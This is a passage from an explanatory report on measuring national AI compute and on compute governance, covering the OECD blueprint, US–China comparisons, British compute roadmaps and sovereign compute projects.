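Other researchers have tried to measure the machines themselves. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, report that in April 2025 the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China around 15%. The table compares these shares with the other measures, including the server count from the Tony Blair Institute's 2023 audit.

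| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top500 machines | November 2022 | 127 | 162 |
| Top500 measured performance | November 2022 | 44% | 11% |
| Servers of all kinds | 2023 audit | 29.3 million | 15.8 million |
| Cloud regions with GPUs | October 2023 | 22 | 27 |
| Cloud regions with A100s | October 2023 | 18 | 9 |
| AI supercomputing power | April 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |

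China leads in the number of Top500 machines and GPU regions. The United States has nearly twice as many servers as China, four times the Top500 performance and about five times the AI supercomputing power. The dates differ, so some of the variation may reflect real change, but most of it probably comes from what each measure includes. The figure for AI supercomputing power is closest to what the blueprint was meant to measure. Secrecy also affects it the most, because researchers can include only the clusters they know about, and an undisclosed one would change each country's share.

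Compute can also be estimated from electrical power, and the British government has expressed its estimate in gigawatts. The operator of a large data centre can keep its chips secret, but it can't easily hide its electricity use from its supplier. However, that electricity also powers cooling and non-AI servers. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so a country could gain a lot of compute with no change in its gigawatts.

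### Which questions governments can answer

The best-answered of the blueprint's three questions so far is how a country compares with others. Officials can find out which types of chip the main cloud providers offer in each country, and they have a rough idea of how far the United States is ahead. But they can't reliably rank two middling countries, such as Italy and Sweden. Each had one cloud region with A100s in 2023, but the number of A100s in each could have been very different.

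Governments can find out how much compute they own or fund by asking the operators. For the commercial cloud, they know whether a given type of chip is present, but not how many there are. For private clusters, they depend on company announcements unless they require disclosure.

How much AI compute a country needs is hardly clearer than it was in 2023, because the cloud census, the live data and the supercomputer rankings all measure supply. The British estimate of demand came from a consultancy's model, and even a perfect count of Britain's chips would not have shown how much compute the country needed.

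## How does the blueprint fit into compute governance, and have governments followed it?

Some people want to know who has AI compute so that more countries, universities and small companies can get access to it. Others want to know so that governments can use compute to monitor AI development, steer it or stop parts of it. The blueprint serves the first aim and proposes no reporting threshold, licence or limit for large training runs.

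Soon after the OECD published the blueprint, a disagreement arose in Britain over the two aims of expanding compute and managing its risks. In March 2023 a government-commissioned review led by Zoubin Ghahramani called for an immediate increase in capacity for AI research, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that the review spent only one short paragraph on the new risks of compute-intensive AI and made no practical recommendations about them. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, proposed tiered access to public compute and a requirement that AI companies report training runs, with licences as a possible later step. One of its five signatories, Lennart Heim, had also contributed to the blueprint,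 which suggests that a person can support both aims.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for compute as a tool for regulating AI. Developers also need data and algorithms, but these are easy to copy, and it is very hard to control who uses them once they are published. Compute is physical, so its owner can refuse access, and inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed and memory. A large cluster is also hard to hide. One with 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, permits and a grid connection.

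Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. In early 2024 NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data centre GPUs. Sastry and colleagues sum up the case for compute governance in four properties: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

The claim that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified" can be true even though the OECD failed to find a single unit for measuring a whole country's compute. An inspector can measure a single cluster if its owner has to cooperate, but most owners don't have to.

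Governments could use these properties to track compute, by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could also change who gets compute, through subsidies or export controls, and enforce rules through controls built into the hardware. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 1,000 accelerators in the earlier example, running at 40% of peak, would take almost eight years to do that much computation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

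Sastry and colleagues list many of the weak points of compute governance themselves. Better algorithms and chips let smaller clusters do what only large ones once could, and some specialised models could be dangerous without using much compute. A satellite image can reveal a data centre but not which models it trains. A regulator trying to find out might have to examine customers' private work, and its files would attract spies. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute alone, and they disagree about which of the stronger measures are desirable.

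### Where access and oversight meet, and where they conflict

Planners and regulators both want to know who has how many chips. Totals for each region or type of user are enough for planners, but regulators need to know how many chips a company can link together for a single job and roughly what it runs on them. The OECD's live cloud data, which record the best type of chip in each zone, are of some use to planners but almost none to regulators.

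Wider access can also support oversight directly. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), guarantees public compute to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. Sastry and colleagues count subsidised compute as a form of governance because it changes who can build AI. They mention the OECD's expert group in a footnote on this point and describe its mission as promoting access.

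The conflict arises because wider access means more places where someone could train a dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues note that international coordination could become harder as more states acquire compute, and that poorer states often have less capacity to prevent misuse. They also cite the opposite view, that more compute in poorer countries would help coordination by making AI development there more visible, but they don't test either claim.

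The size of the machines probably matters more than the number of countries that have them. Britain's AI Research Resource, a group of public AI supercomputers, had a combined speed of 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025, or 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it would take about 138 days to reach the American reporting threshold. The government plans 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, which would cut the time to a week if all the machines could work on one job. They probably couldn't, because the plan combines several supercomputers with rented cloud services. Even so, a country that scales up adds more organisations that a regulator would want to watch than one that scales out with small university clusters, which adds hardly any.

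### What a host country can enforce

Lehdonvirta and colleagues ask which states could use compute to govern AI. States can enforce their laws most easily on their own territory, so a country that hosts advanced training chips could require audits of developers' algorithms and data before training begins. A country with only older chips could decide which finished systems run on them. Countries in the "Compute Desert" could do neither through the public cloud.

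This power would matter most to countries that have no other way to influence AI companies. The United States has jurisdiction over many of the developers, and the European Union controls a market they want to sell in. A small country may have neither advantage.

But hosting data centres gives a country less power than it first appears to. Developers can usually train models elsewhere, so a small country with strict rules might lose their business. Cloud companies also have to obey their home governments. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can use warrants to demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world, and China's National Intelligence Law may also apply abroad. The host could inspect a data centre or order its operator to stop a computing job, but it couldn't make a foreign company run its next job there or make the US government approve exports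 of the next generation of chips.

### British plans since 2023

Britain is the fullest test of whether governments have followed the blueprint's recommendations. Britain's 2023 review can't have been a response to the blueprint, because the review was already under way in 2022 and the blueprint mentions it. A British official co-chaired the OECD's expert group, so either document could have influenced the other.

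After the review, the government promised about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer (one that can perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second), but the next government cancelled it. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), a briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, cites the cancellation as an example of how hard it is to secure long-term funding. In 2025 DSIT promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due to start work in 2027.

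The 2025 roadmap and its evidence annex come much closer to the exercise the OECD had in mind. They give figures for both the public system and the country as a whole:

| | AI Research Resource | All UK data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Current stock | 21 AI exaFLOPS (2025) | 1.8 GW (2024) |
| Estimated demand in 2030 | up to 420 exaFLOPS of extra public-sector demand | 5.1 to 8.5 GW |
| Supply in 2030 | 420 AI exaFLOPS planned | 3.3 GW projected |
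| Money | over £1 billion, public | mostly private; £44 billion in the 12 months before the roadmap |

The existing capacity of 1.8 GW is the most certain of these figures. It powers around 330 data centres, and AI accounts for only about a third of the demand on them.

The estimates of need are less reliable. The annex's expected gap of 3 GW in 2030 is based on medium demand of 6.3 GW and supply of 3.3 GW. But in the UK government's medium supply scenario, where Britain resolves its grid connection delays, supply reaches 5.3 GW by 2030 and the gap would be only 1 GW. Confusingly, DSIT also forecasts a need for at least 6 GW of "AI-capable" capacity, although the annex's 6.3 GW includes ordinary computing.

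The annex bases the twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource on public-sector demand, which comes mainly from running AI models in healthcare. But DSIT intends much of the resource for scientific research and other projects that apply for time on it. A grant of computer time for a research project is poorly suited to a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because the hospital needs a service that is always available.

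The annex projects that Britain's share of the world's data centre capacity will halve, from 3% in 2024 to 1.5% in 2030. British capacity would nearly double over the same period, but other countries would build faster, so the falling share doesn't show that British users will have too little capacity.

The roadmap covers much of what the blueprint lists under effectiveness and resilience, including skills, rules for allocating compute, security and energy. It doesn't mention the OECD, and the annex cites the blueprint only once, in an endnote to a remark that AI professionals need the right skills to use compute well. So Britain has done much of what the blueprint recommends, but nothing in the documents indicates that it did so because of the blueprint. On 30 July 2026 an OECD analyst added an entry called *UK National AI Infrastructure Roadmap* (2026) to the organisation's policy database,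 which shows that the OECD tracks British policy but isn't evidence that the OECD influenced it.

Canada and India have also committed large sums. DSIT counts Canada among the countries with multibillion-dollar commitments to public compute. Davies and Vipra put India's subsidies for buying GPUs at $600 million. The UK government's figure for India is $1.3 billion, which probably covers more than chips. A country can commit this money without answering any of the blueprint's three questions.

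Researchers have mostly used the blueprint as a reference. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, for instance, cite it for its count of supercomputers by country and its description of the supply chain.

### The dispute over sovereign compute

Many governments now want compute that they control, or that is at least located in their own country. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracked 185 government-backed AI projects as of June 2026. Infrastructure such as data centres and GPU clusters made up 59% of them. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

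Security is part of the case for such projects. Sastry and colleagues warn that foreign data centres may expose a country to spying, sabotage, price rises and political pressure. DSIT wants Britain to be able to protect sensitive data and direct compute to national priorities, though it says it does not define sovereignty as "isolation or self-sufficiency". Owning machines also gives a government some bargaining power with cloud companies, because it has an alternative if they raise their prices.

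The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a background note for its competition committee, also discusses bargaining power. Customers often find it hard to leave a supplier because of long contracts, fees for moving data out of a cloud, and software that works only with one company's chips. Access to public supercomputers can help stop dominant companies from excluding rivals or exploiting customers. The note gives governments a better economic reason for public compute than the blueprint did, because it identifies a market failure that public machines might reduce.

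The obvious objection is cost. British data centres paid about four times as much for power as American ones in 2023, according to the UK government, and took over two years to build and connect. Idle time raises the cost further. For an accelerator that costs £36,000 and lasts five years (43,800 hours), the chip alone would cost £1.17 per hour of use if it were busy 70% of the time, and £2.35 if it were busy 35% of the time.

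DSIT describes Britain's public systems as routinely oversubscribed, so there is little sign of idle machines there. Idle machines are a greater risk for a country that buys one enormous system before it knows who will use it. Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, heard that most researchers and start-ups need small GPU clusters, good software and support. AI companies often want access on demand rather than having to bid for time on a large shared system.

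Another objection is that sovereign projects still rely on American technology, and the best evidence for this comes from CNAS. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. NVIDIA supplies GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. In Britain, the government names the American companies NVIDIA, HPE, Dell and Intel as partners in its AI Research Resource.

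The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after CNAS first published the index in April 2026. A project with only domestic partners can still run on foreign chips, so the increase doesn't necessarily show growing independence. For example, all the listed partners in A.X K1, a South Korean language model, are Korean, but they trained it on up to 1,536 NVIDIA GPUs.

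Spending is also far more concentrated than the projects themselves. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten biggest spenders for about 90%. These totals include both money already spent and plans that may never happen. The University of Cape Town has a much smaller project, with a grant of about $4.2 million for shared AI computing and a target of 300 users by the project's third year. For most countries, a project close to that size is more realistic than one like Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud.

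CNAS correctly concludes that a country which builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure" to another part of the American supply chain, but the shift can still be useful. A cloud company can cut off a customer overnight, whereas a buyer whose chip supplier stops selling keeps the chips it already has. Those chips may work for years, though they will fall behind newer ones. Abu Dhabi gets less of this protection than its spending suggests, because the American company Oracle operates its sovereign cloud, and American warrants might reach data that Oracle holds there.

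Some proposals for compute governance would weaken this protection further. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that regulators could restrict remotely. If the American government could switch off chips in another country, owning them would give that country much less independence. A government that buys chips for sovereignty therefore has good reason to oppose remote restrictions, one of the stronger tools for controlling dangerous AI.

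The design of public compute schemes matters as much as their size. Cloud credits are quick to set up, but Sastry and colleagues note that they can strengthen the largest providers. The OECD warns that badly designed public-private partnerships can do the same, and that governments may favour national champions. Davies and Vipra found that governments most often require users of public compute to publish their research openly or adopt particular licences. Few ask for equity or a share of the profits, although doing so would be one way to stop private companies from capturing most of the value.
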